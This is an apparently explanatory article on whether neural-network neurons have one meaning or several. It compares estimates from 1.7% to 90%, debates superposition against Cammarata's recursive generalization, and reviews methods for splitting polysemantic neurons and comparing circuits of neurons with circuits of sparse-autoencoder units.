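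*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also complicates Cammarata's account. It used sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found curve detectors that weren't apparent from single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts, but they might split a genuine V-shape detector too, into V shapes on cats and V shapes on cars, so the splits alone aren't decisive. The missing curve detectors are harder to explain, because a curve at a particular angle is a simple visual property and other neurons in the network already detect curves. The directions that represent the missing curves may not line up with neurons, whether or not the layer has more features than neurons.

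#### Features hidden in weak activations

Recursive generalization may describe a neuron's strong activations but miss superposition in its weak ones. Suppose a feature raises 100 neurons to an activation of 0.1 each. A later neuron with an input weight of 0.1 for each of them would receive 100 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 1, as much as it would from a single neuron with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1. Each of the 100 neurons could still have a clear main meaning, and this feature would never appear among the passages that activate them most.

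Hindustan Times reports that Nanda thinks researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand everything it does.

In a later Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. This raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%, which is strong evidence that most of its ordinary predictions don't depend on weak activations.

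An average can still hide large effects on rare features. If removing weak activations made the error ten times as large on one token in 10,000, and the error on those tokens was average to begin with, the overall error would rise by only about 0.09%. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what we treat as a single concept.

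### How to tell recursive generalization from superposition

The two accounts lead to different expectations about which features share a neuron and when:

| Observation | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Features on the same neuron | rarely occur together, and needn't be similar | resemble each other, directly or through intermediate steps |
| New responses during training | can appear without any link to earlier ones | grow out of earlier ones |
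| Retraining from different random weights | many groupings change | similar groupings return |
| Smaller network | more unrelated mixtures | broader concepts |

Researchers can directly test how a neuron's responses develop by comparing saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Recursive generalization is supported if the neuron regularly responds to "diy" before "do it yourself", but the proposed chain is wrong if the response to "do it yourself" comes first. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they began to respond to additional things that were reasonably related to what they already responded to, though what counts as reasonable again depends on the observer.

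Retraining the model from different random weights provides a test that relies less on such judgements. The researcher lists pairs of features that share a neuron in one run and counts how often the same pairs share a neuron in the other runs. As a control, they do the same for pairs that didn't share a neuron in the first run but whose features are just as common and appear together just as rarely. If the original pairs share a neuron in the other runs much more often than the controls do, the pairing probably depends on something about the features themselves. That would be evidence against arbitrary packing, even if nobody could identify how the features are related.

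Groupings that change from run to run would be evidence against recursive generalization. They wouldn't establish superposition, because accidents of training should also produce different groupings each time. Superposition also requires later neurons to separate the mixed features, and it should cause errors when the wrong features occur at the same time, as when A and B together looked like C.

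Researchers could look for these errors with the phrase neurons. They would first find several neurons that jointly represent "social security" and check that increasing the activation of any one alone has little effect on later layers. They would then increase the activation of all of them together on a sentence without the phrase. If the model began to predict words such as "benefits", later layers would be responding to the combination as they do to "social security". If ordinary text that activated the same neurons through other phrases had the same effect, the model would be making an error that superposition predicts and that neurons with one meaning each would not produce.

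## How many neurons have one main meaning?

Published estimates of the share of neurons with one main meaning range from 1.7% to about 90%. Much of this gap comes from differences in what researchers counted, since two of the estimates are for the same model and differ by 68 percentage points.

### The SoLU experiment

One of the first counts came from an attempt to make neurons easier to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in Anthropic's language models with a new one, called SoLU:

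SoLU(x)_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

Here x is the list of readings of all the neurons in a layer. ReLU treats each neuron separately, but under SoLU a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. Suppose four neurons have readings (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). It turns (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector with the same Euclidean length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). SoLU therefore shrinks a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron, so training should favor giving features their own neurons.

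With SoLU alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU raised their performance to that of ordinary models of nearly the same size.

Three of the authors judged the neurons. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 snippets of text in which the tokens that strongly activated it were shaded red. They spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern, and counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music. The judges didn't know which neurons came from SoLU models.

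"Softmax Linear Units" reports a test of 60 neurons from each of ten models, with one ordinary and one SoLU model at each of five sizes. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the largest models, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%. That difference is only about five neurons, so it could easily be due to chance. The 25-point gap in the four smaller sizes is based on 240 neurons of each kind and is much too large to be chance.

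SoLU accounts for only part of this gain. In a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but not SoLU, the share was about halfway between those of the other two models.

The judges also disagreed about neurons from ordinary models, even though they used the same written rule. One passed about 20% of them and the other two about 40%, though all three passed about 60% of SoLU neurons. When they discussed this afterwards, the first judge seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations.

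#### Features that the heatmap may have missed

The normalisation step that restored performance also made the result harder to interpret. If every activation in a layer is ten times smaller, normalisation makes them all ten times larger again. SoLU divides all the activations in a layer by the same sum, so normalisation cancels that division:

Norm(SoLU(x)) = Norm(x · e^x)

The judges saw activations from before normalisation, where a feature spread over many neurons would have looked faint. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU shrinks such features and that normalisation scales them back up whenever no strongly active neuron dominates the layer. The features would then be nearly invisible on a heatmap but still affect the model's predictions.

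To check this, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. Unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after normalisation than before it. This supports the suspicion, although he covered only one neuron and did not sort the examples blind.

The researchers later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron with one meaning at the top of its range may have others lower down. They found this especially likely in models designed to make the strongest activations clear. The judges also saw few examples where the supposed pattern occurred but the neuron did not activate. The reported percentages therefore describe how many neurons respond most strongly to passages that look alike, and the share with one meaning across the whole range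 is probably lower.

The evidence was better for some neurons, such as one in a one-layer SoLU model that responded to Base64 text. Its output weights raised the scores of strings of jumbled upper- and lower-case letters and lowered those of common English words. A one-layer model has no later MLP to transform this output, so the neuron's direct effect on the scores is good evidence of what it does.

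### What the 1.7% measured

The lowest estimate, 1.7%, comes from the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023. OpenAI scored each label by having a simulator predict the neuron's activations from it. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the labels captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the model's 307,200 neurons. That is 1.7%, so this count is very probably the source of the estimate. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* attributes the 1.7% to OpenAI's most generous measure.

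The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation, so a label needed a correlation of about 0.71 to pass. A neuron with only one meaning could fail because its label was poor, or because the simulator predicted the right tokens but the wrong strengths. For example, the label "expressions of time" gave the earlier invented neuron for days of the week a correlation of 0.67, which captures 45% of the variance. The neuron would fail with that label but pass easily with a better one.

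The test could also pass a neuron with several meanings, since its five random passages could easily miss a rare one. But the threshold was so demanding and the labels so weak that the test probably rejected far more neurons with one meaning than it passed neurons with several. The 1.7% is best understood as the share of neurons for which the 2023 tools produced a good label, and the other 98.3% didn't necessarily have several meanings.

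### The 2026 audits

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed recursive generalization, the idea that a neuron's meanings branch out from one another. It also included two new estimates. For the first, Hindustan Times reports, he returned to GPT-2 XL and used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons, and he now thinks about 70% have just one main meaning.

A sample of 500 is large enough that, if every judgement was right, the true share in the whole model is probably within four percentage points of 70%. Mistakes in the judgements could shift the estimate by much more, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce them.

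The second estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and it counts poles instead of neurons:

| Judgement | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

Cammarata writes that the poles with one main meaning often have small related meanings too. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

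The meaning of "one main job" depends on whether the judge read weak activations as well as strong ones, and on how large an offshoot could be before it counted as a second job. Neither Hindustan Times nor IBTimes UK gives these rules in its report of the results. Head Topics notes that the Qwen3-32B percentages depend on certain thresholds. Without knowing those thresholds, we can't tell whether a pole with a main job on 60% of its activations would have passed.

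The three categories also have no obvious place for a pole with two clear but unrelated functions. Such poles would matter most to someone looking for superposition. Since the three shares add up to about 100%, these poles must either be very rare or be among those "not yet understood". Cammarata thinks polysemanticity often reflects the observer more than the neuron, so he might well count them as not yet understood, but someone else could reasonably call them polysemantic.

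#### Whether anyone has confirmed the results

Goodfire published the technical companion paper, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, after IBTimes UK covered the essay. They found that removing weak activations does little harm to ordinary predictions, which makes it more reasonable to focus on strong ones. But the experiment used a different Qwen model and didn't require anyone to judge what the neurons meant, so it doesn't confirm the 90% figure.

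A Head Topics article that mentions Cammarata's 30 October revision of the essay still describes the findings as unverified and not peer reviewed. It quotes Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, who urges caution until other researchers have checked the findings.

A useful check would be to have several people judge the same neurons without knowing Cammarata's answers. The set should include some fake neurons, made by combining the passages of two real ones, to show how often the judges imagine connections between passages.

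### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

This table shows what each estimate counted:

| Estimate | Unit | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models with 1–40 layers, 2022 | neuron | one rule explains at least 80% of the strongest activations | about 35% |
| SoLU models with 1–40 layers, 2022 | neuron | the same rule | about 60% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | neuron | GPT-4's label captures over half of the variance | 1.7% |
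| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | neuron | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | pole | one main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL estimates are the easiest to compare because the neurons are the same. So apart from a small sampling error, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the new criterion and tools.

An experiment could separate the effects of the criterion and the tools. Researchers would use Cammarata's tools to write new labels for his 500 neurons, then score the labels with OpenAI's original simulator and threshold. Probably about eight or nine of the 500 would have passed in 2023. If roughly 350 passed with the new labels, poor labels were the main reason so few passed in 2023. If only about nine passed, the looser criterion would explain most of the increase. The result would probably fall in between, since a label can describe a neuron's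 main meaning correctly and still predict the strength of its activations badly.

The 70% and 90% figures come from different models and count different units. GPT-2 XL's activation function never returns a value below about −0.17, so its neurons have only one pole worth interpreting. Qwen3-32B has gated neurons, which can be strongly active in both directions.

Suppose 90% of the poles in a gated model have one main job, counting both poles of every neuron. If the other 10% are all in different neurons, then each pole has one main job in 80% of neurons. If they are always both poles of the same neuron, the figure is 90%. Even these neurons may have two meanings, since each pole can have a different job. Transluce's neuron for the east coast and the Pacific Northwest would count as two poles with one main job, but it might also count as one neuron with two meanings.

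Counting poles makes sense for gated neurons. But on a heatmap with a separate colour for each sign, the 90% measures how often one label is enough for a single colour, not for the whole neuron.

The newer model might also have clearer neurons. Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. The 2022 results for ordinary models give little support for steady improvement with size, since about a third of neurons passed in both the smallest and largest models. But Elhage and colleagues suspected that neurons in the largest models represented more sophisticated concepts, which their judges couldn't recognise in two minutes. Modern tools might find those patterns, so auditing several sizes of one model family with the same tools and rules would be a much better test.

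### One neuron, several verdicts

The effect of the criterion is easiest to see with an invented neuron. Suppose it responds to bread and baking. During training, it also begins to respond to "dough" as slang for money, and from there to wages and cash. It responds to tennis scores too, for no apparent reason. On a large corpus, it fires on 10,000 tokens:

| Subject | All activations | Strongest 1% | Average activation |
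|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and baking | 5,500 | 92 | 3 |
| "Dough" and "bread" as slang for money | 1,500 | 8 | 2 |
| Wages and cash | 2,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Tennis scores | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a neuron has one meaning if at least 80% of its activations fit that meaning. The verdict still depends on which activations we include and on what we treat as one meaning:

| Rule | Share that fits | One meaning? |
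|---|---|---|
| Strongest 1%, baking only | 92% | yes |
| All activations, baking only | 55% | no |
| All activations, weighted by strength, baking only | 73% | no |
| All activations, baking and its money offshoots | 90% | yes |

The neuron passes as having one main meaning under two rules. If judges look only at the strongest 1%, they see almost none of the slang and none of the wages or tennis scores. If they count the offshoots as part of that meaning, the slang and the wages fit, and the tennis scores are too few to change the verdict. A single percentage for a whole model wouldn't show which rule the judges had used.

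The threshold matters too. If the main meaning needed to cover only half of the activations, the neuron would pass under all four rules. But its responses to money make up 35% of its activations, too large a share to call a small offshoot. A judge in an audit like Cammarata's might therefore put it under "two related jobs". Another judge who didn't think of the word "dough" might see no connection between baking and wages.

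Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons. Of these, 350 respond to one thing throughout their range, 550 are like the baking neuron, and 100 respond to unrelated things even at their strongest. If we judge all activations and don't allow offshoots, 35% of the neurons have one meaning. If we judge only the strongest 1% of activations, or allow offshoots, 90% of the same neurons do.

### The dispute over the definition

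Neel Nanda's main objection is that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. For example, someone who relied on the label "baking" for the baking neuron would be wrong about 45% of its activations, even if an audit had decided that baking was its one main meaning. Adding money to the label would make it more accurate, but it would then be less clear why the neuron should count as having one meaning. Nanda finds the work interesting but, as IBTimes UK quotes him, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

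Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay about Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These seem unrelated until you know that all are made in Italy. The example shows how a reader can miss a connection, but also how easily a broad label can fit. Italy produces so many things that "made in Italy" would cover most random lists of goods. The label becomes convincing only if the neuron also responds to Italian products that weren't on the list, and doesn't respond to German sports cars.

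Cammarata partly accepts the problem of definition. When a neuron has two or three meanings, he suggests regarding them as one group, because the network treats them as similar. Researchers could test that claim on the baking neuron by ablating it in passages about baking and in passages about wages, then comparing which predictions changed. If the same kinds of words became less likely in both, the model would be using the neuron similarly for both subjects. If "oven" became less likely in the baking passages and "salary" in the wage passages, later layers would be using the context to separate the two subjects, and calling them one meaning would be harder to defend.

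In his revision of 30 October, he makes a similar concession about the best-known example. According to Head Topics, the revised essay says that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, which share a V shape. The neuron also responds to the nose of a bullet train, which supports the V-shape explanation. A critic's description of the neuron as detecting several kinds of object and Cammarata's description of it as detecting one shape may both be accurate.

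He also questions whether counting meanings is the right approach. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he says he now thinks of neurons as "control flow", the part of a program that determines which steps run next. On this view, a neuron often opens or closes a region of the network, and monosemanticity is "almost the wrong question" because the important thing is which signals the neuron lets through.

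This is a reasonable response to a neuron like the one for baking, which might perform one useful operation on several subjects. But it makes the 90% weaker evidence for his view. To support a claim about control flow, an audit would have to record what changes in later layers when each neuron is active, rather than judge whether the neuron's passages have something in common.

Another objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the definition. Head Topics reports the argument that understanding a model requires explaining how its neurons work together, not just labeling each one. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Each neuron could have one main meaning and pass an audit, but their labels would not reveal the plan.

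## What can be done with a neuron that has several meanings?

No single label fits the invented neuron that responds to baking, money and tennis scores. A researcher can keep the neuron as the unit of explanation and describe its meanings separately, either by sorting the passages that activate it or by splitting its weights. The alternative is to explain combinations of neurons instead, looking for combinations that each respond to one thing.

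### Sorting the passages

The obvious way to sort passages is by their meaning, but as the "bank" example showed, this can separate passages that activate the neuron for the same reason. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, instead compares what the neuron reads at each token. The method multiplies the neuron's input weights and the residual stream x entry by entry, without adding up the products:

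e = w_in ⊙ x

Suppose a neuron's input weights w_in are (2, 1, 1), and e is the elementwise product of w_in and the input x. At a token about baking, x is (1, 0, 1), so e is (2, 0, 1). At a token about tennis, x is (0, 3, 0), so e is (0, 3, 0). The entries of e add up to 3 in both cases, so a heatmap would give the two tokens the same colour. But the nonzero entries are in different positions, so a clustering program can put the tokens in separate groups.

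A drawback is that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so rotating it would change the products, and perhaps the groups, without changing the neuron's readings.

*NeuronScope* uses language models to separate a neuron's meanings. GPT-4o reads the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, writes several broad explanations and splits them into statements with one condition each. A clustering program groups similar statements, rather than the passages themselves, and keeps the most central statement from each group. GPT-4o then revises each of these up to five times, using a simulator's correlation score as feedback.

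The tests covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of several layers. The pipeline found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revising the labels raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.334 to 0.390 in layer 10 of Llama. The only numerical baseline is the same pipeline without revision, so these scores don't show that several labels describe a neuron better than one does.

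The counts may also be too high. Three of one Llama neuron's labels are for the word "Rolla", towns known for some institution, and any town in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so these look like three guesses about how broad one meaning is. Another neuron got six labels, three of which concern the # sign or comments in code. One of those three also mentions oddly placed double curly braces, which the paper uses elsewhere to mark the tokens on which a neuron fired, so that label may partly describe the highlighting. None of the six labels matches GPT-4o's early statements about calculation.

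### Splitting the weights by vocabulary

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* presents ROTATE, a method that finds a neuron's meanings without running the model on any text. It breaks a weight vector into "vocabulary channels", which are directions that each strongly affect a small set of tokens.

The program starts with one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, and multiplies it by the vocabulary matrix W_U to get a score for every token. If w mixes several meanings, its high scores should be spread over several groups of tokens. The program measures how concentrated the scores are by their kurtosis:

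Kurt(z) = average of ((z_t − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here z_t is the score of token t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. If a direction raises the scores of 1% of tokens by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the kurtosis is about 95. If it raises two such groups, 2% of tokens in total, the kurtosis falls to about 45.

The program then searches for a vector v, of the same length as w, that minimises

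L = −λ · log(1 + Kurt(W_U · v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards concentrated scores, and the cosine term penalises v for pointing away from w, with λ setting the balance between them. The researchers write v as a reflection of w, which fixes its length but lets it point in any direction, so only the cosine term keeps a channel aligned with the neuron.

Repeating this search from a new random start usually finds the same channel, so the program removes the tokens with the most extreme scores from the kurtosis calculation before each new search. After 50 searches, a language model describes each channel from its top 50 tokens and the passages that match it best. Splitting every neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes about 6.7 hours on a single H100 chip.

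The method depends on the assumption that concentrated scores indicate a single meaning. As evidence, the researchers took neurons in Llama-2-7B that earlier work had linked to clear concepts. The median one had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in the same layers. But those neurons already stood out for clear patterns in their vocabulary scores, so the comparison is somewhat circular.

#### How well the channels describe the neuron

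The researchers tested 100 random neurons from each of four layers. For the input test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fitted. For the matching test, a judge saw a passage that strongly activated the neuron and chose between the description of its best-matching channel and four descriptions from other neurons. The baselines used units from existing sparse autoencoders, chosen because their directions were closest to that of the neuron's weights.

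| Layer | Input test, channels | Input test, best SAE baseline | Input test, random | Matching test, channels | Matching test, best SAE baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time in the matching test. The channels did better than the baselines in every layer, though nobody had trained those autoencoders to split a neuron's weights. Between 29% and 54% of the channels also failed the input test, so a list of a neuron's channels contains many doubtful entries.

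Another check makes me more cautious. For 20 Gemma neurons, the researchers looked up where each channel's top tokens ranked in the list of tokens scored with the whole weight vector. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to where a randomly chosen token would fall. They take this as evidence that channels reveal tokens the whole-vector list misses. It could also mean that some channels' top tokens are ones the neuron hardly distinguishes from any others.

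The researchers also removed single channels from the weights. With v scaled to length 1, the new weights are

w′ = w − (w · v) · v

Removing a passage's best-matching channel from the gate weights pushed the activation towards zero, while removing another channel left it nearly unchanged. This is partly a result of the design, because removing a channel lowers the gate reading by (w · v)(v · x), and the researchers had matched each passage to the channel with the largest v · x.

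One experiment on the output weights inserted the weight vector into a prompt in place of a word and had the model describe it. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87–90% less frequent in the descriptions, whereas removing a different channel made them 14–24% more frequent on average. This is good evidence that the channels separate what the vector encodes, but it doesn't show how the neuron affects predictions on ordinary text.

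Combining the channel descriptions into a summary gave the clearest benefit on passages that activate the neuron less strongly. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a judge preferred these summaries to Transluce's labels 63–69% of the time. However, the judge didn't penalise themes that never activate the neuron, which favours methods that list many themes. ROTATE also can't find meanings that don't correspond to vocabulary tokens, such as a neuron's response to position or its effect on the model's confidence.

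### Subunits that add up to the original

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights differently and keeps the model's behaviour exactly the same. It uses the same entry-by-entry products as Foote, but with the activations of the previous layer. It clusters the products for a unit's strongest activations, and each cluster becomes a subunit. If one cluster depends on an incoming connection much more than the other clusters do, its subunit gets that connection's whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share the weight.

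Suppose a unit has weights (4, 3, 2). The first connection matters mainly for dogs, the second mainly for violins, and the third for both. The unit can be split into a dog subunit with weights (4, 0, 1) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 1). For the input (1, 0, 1), the subunits return 5 and 1, which add up to the original unit's 6.

The sum is exact for every input, but it would also be exact for a random division of the weights, so the evidence for the groups has to come from the subunits' responses. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, Bağcı and colleagues measured how similar each unit's 100 strongest images were. The average similarity score was 36.2 for the original units, 64.9 for the subunits and 56.9 for the best sparse autoencoder. Single concepts also predicted the subunits' activations better across all test images, including weak activations, with a correlation of 0.34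 instead of 0.10.

The results for language were mixed. In the small model Gemma 3 270M, labels predicted the strength of activations better for the subunits than for any learned units, although every method scored low. Some autoencoders did better than the subunits on other tests, such as one that involved picking out the passage that doesn't belong with four others.

These language tests split the coordinates of the MLP's output, not the neurons inside it. The output has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are likely to mix meanings and are an easy baseline to beat. Splitting a neuron inside the MLP would also be harder, because its subunits sum to the neuron's value only before the nonlinearity. If two subunits have readings of 3 and −1, for example, the neuron's output is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, but applying ReLU to each reading separately gives a sum of 3. For a gated neuron, a researcher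 would have to split both the gate and the "in" readings.

### Replacing neurons with learned combinations

If a layer represents features in superposition, splitting one neuron recovers at most that neuron's share of each feature. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for combinations across the whole layer instead. Given the layer's activations a, an SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc · (a − b_pre) + b_enc)

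â = W_dec · f + b_pre

The list f usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons. Each entry is one learned unit, and the matching column of W_dec is the combination of neurons that represents it. A standard training objective is to minimise

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i

The first term makes the rebuilt activations â resemble the originals, and the second is a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. Training also holds the columns of W_dec at length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest units.

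In the earlier example, three features share two neurons, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.7, 0.7). An SAE could rebuild C's activations from the units for A and B at 0.7 each, with a penalty of 1.4λ. A separate unit for C needs an activation of only 0.99, with a penalty of 0.99λ, so training favours giving C its own unit. But when A and B are both present, the activations are (1, 1), and using the unit for C again gives the smaller penalty, 1.41λ instead of 2λ. The SAE would then tend to represent A and B together as C, the same error that occurred in the next layer there.

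In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. An annotator rated neurons and learned units without knowing which were which, using passages drawn from each one's whole range of activation. The median learned unit scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0. A score of 12 meant that the annotator had a confident, specific hypothesis that fitted both the passages and the output weights.

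This was strong evidence for that model, because the ratings covered weak activations as well as strong ones. But a single layer of 512 neurons has to handle everything the model computes between attention and output, so its neurons may share features far more than those of a large model. The 2026 audits of larger models found many more neurons with one main meaning, although they used looser rules.

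#### What learned units leave out

An SAE's output â never matches the original activations exactly. In Bağcı and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, a standard SAE reproduced only 48% of the variance in the activations, and putting its output back into the model lowered image-classification accuracy from 84.3% to 77.6%. Another type reproduced 99.97%, but the images that activated each of its units most strongly were less alike than those for the original units. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reproduce has no label, and the model may be using it.

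Arora and colleagues list two further faults, splitting and absorption. Splitting happens when one feature becomes several units. An SAE might have a single unit for music, while a larger SAE trained on the same activations has separate units for jazz, opera and hymns. All of these units may be accurate, but we can't work out how many features the model has by counting them.

Absorption makes a unit inactive in some cases that its label covers. Suppose one unit responds to words that begin with S and another to the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the sparsity penalty is lower if only one is. Training can therefore add the "begins with S" direction to the unit for "short" and leave the general unit inactive on that word. Someone reading the passages that most strongly activate the general unit would see a clear pattern and miss the exception.

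#### Factorising the activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, find combinations of neurons without training an encoder. They put the layer's activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

A ≈ Z · Y, with no negative entries in Y

Each column of Z is a combination of neurons, and Y gives the amount of each combination at each token. For the earlier features P = (1, 0.5) and Q = (0.5, 1), activations of (1.5, 1.5) would break down into one unit of each. The amounts in Y can't be negative, so one combination can't be subtracted to cancel another, which rules out many confusing solutions. The entries of Z can still be negative, so the method also suits gated neurons.

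According to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the resulting features steer a model's output better than SAE features do. In Bağcı and colleagues' comparison on DINOv2, judges found the images that most strongly activated its units coherent more often than those for any other method, including DUNE, but it reproduced only 57% of the variance in the activations. Bağcı and colleagues had added a sparsity penalty and fitted the method to a subsample of the data, so other versions may reproduce more.

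### Do learned units give smaller circuits than neurons?

A circuit is a set of units that together produce some behaviour. If learned units correspond better to the steps of the model's computation, a circuit should need fewer learned units than neurons. Earlier comparisons appeared to confirm this, but as we saw, they treated coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons.

This put neurons at a disadvantage because each neuron writes to many output coordinates at once. Suppose a neuron's output vector has entries of equal size in all 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. A circuit made of neurons can include that neuron's whole contribution with one unit. A circuit made of output coordinates needs about 3,700 of them to keep 90% of the contribution, and each coordinate also carries contributions from the layer's other neurons. An SAE trained on the same output could learn the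 neuron's output vector as a single unit. The comparison was therefore between SAE units fitted to the activations and coordinates that would not be expected to match individual neurons or features.

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on verb agreement, using the neurons' own activations. For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranked ones as a circuit on 40 new pairs. They scored each circuit on faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when only the circuit runs normally. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit's activations are replaced with their averages.

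With integrated gradients as the ranking method, circuits of neurons were a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE units. The remaining difference came from the ranking method and disappeared with RelP.

RelP corrects the double counting that occurs when activations are multiplied by gradients in a gated MLP. Suppose a neuron's activation is the product of 2 and 3, which is 6. The gradient for the first factor is 3, so its score is 2 · 3 = 6. The second factor also scores 6, and the total of 12 is twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication, so each factor scores 3 and the total is 6. It also treats some quantities as constants for the given input, including attention weights and the divisor in normalisation. As a result, the scores in each layer add up to the same total.

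With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to the ideal scores of 1 and 0, and SAE units no longer had a clear advantage. The same neuron at two tokens counts as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Arora and colleagues also let the SAE circuits include the unlabelled error term when it ranked highly enough, so the comparison wasn't unfair to SAEs in that respect.

The same pattern appeared in two Gemma 2 models. But the SAEs came from public collections, and better ones might give smaller circuits. Verb agreement is also a simple task with only two possible answers, so neurons might compare less well with SAEs on behaviour that depends on many rare features. The result mainly means that anyone who proposes a new kind of learned unit now has to show that it does better than the model's existing neurons.

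### What a small circuit does not show

A small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has one meaning. Suppose a neuron in the verb-agreement circuit responds to both plural subjects and lists of ingredients. Because none of the test sentences contains a list of ingredients, the circuit's faithfulness and completeness would be the same if the neuron responded only to plural subjects.

Small circuits are also compatible with superposition. If the model represents "plural subject" by a combination of 50 neurons, each of which also belongs to other combinations, a circuit for verb agreement could still contain few neurons. The circuit's size measures how many neurons verb agreement depends on, but not how many other behaviours depend on the same neurons.

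A circuit with few neurons can still be complicated. Arora and colleagues also traced the connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, and needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

To find out whether the neurons have other meanings, a researcher would have to record each neuron's activations on a general corpus and sample passages from the whole range. Other meanings may not matter for explaining verb agreement, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to change the model by editing a neuron, because turning down the plural-subject neuron could also change how the model writes recipes.
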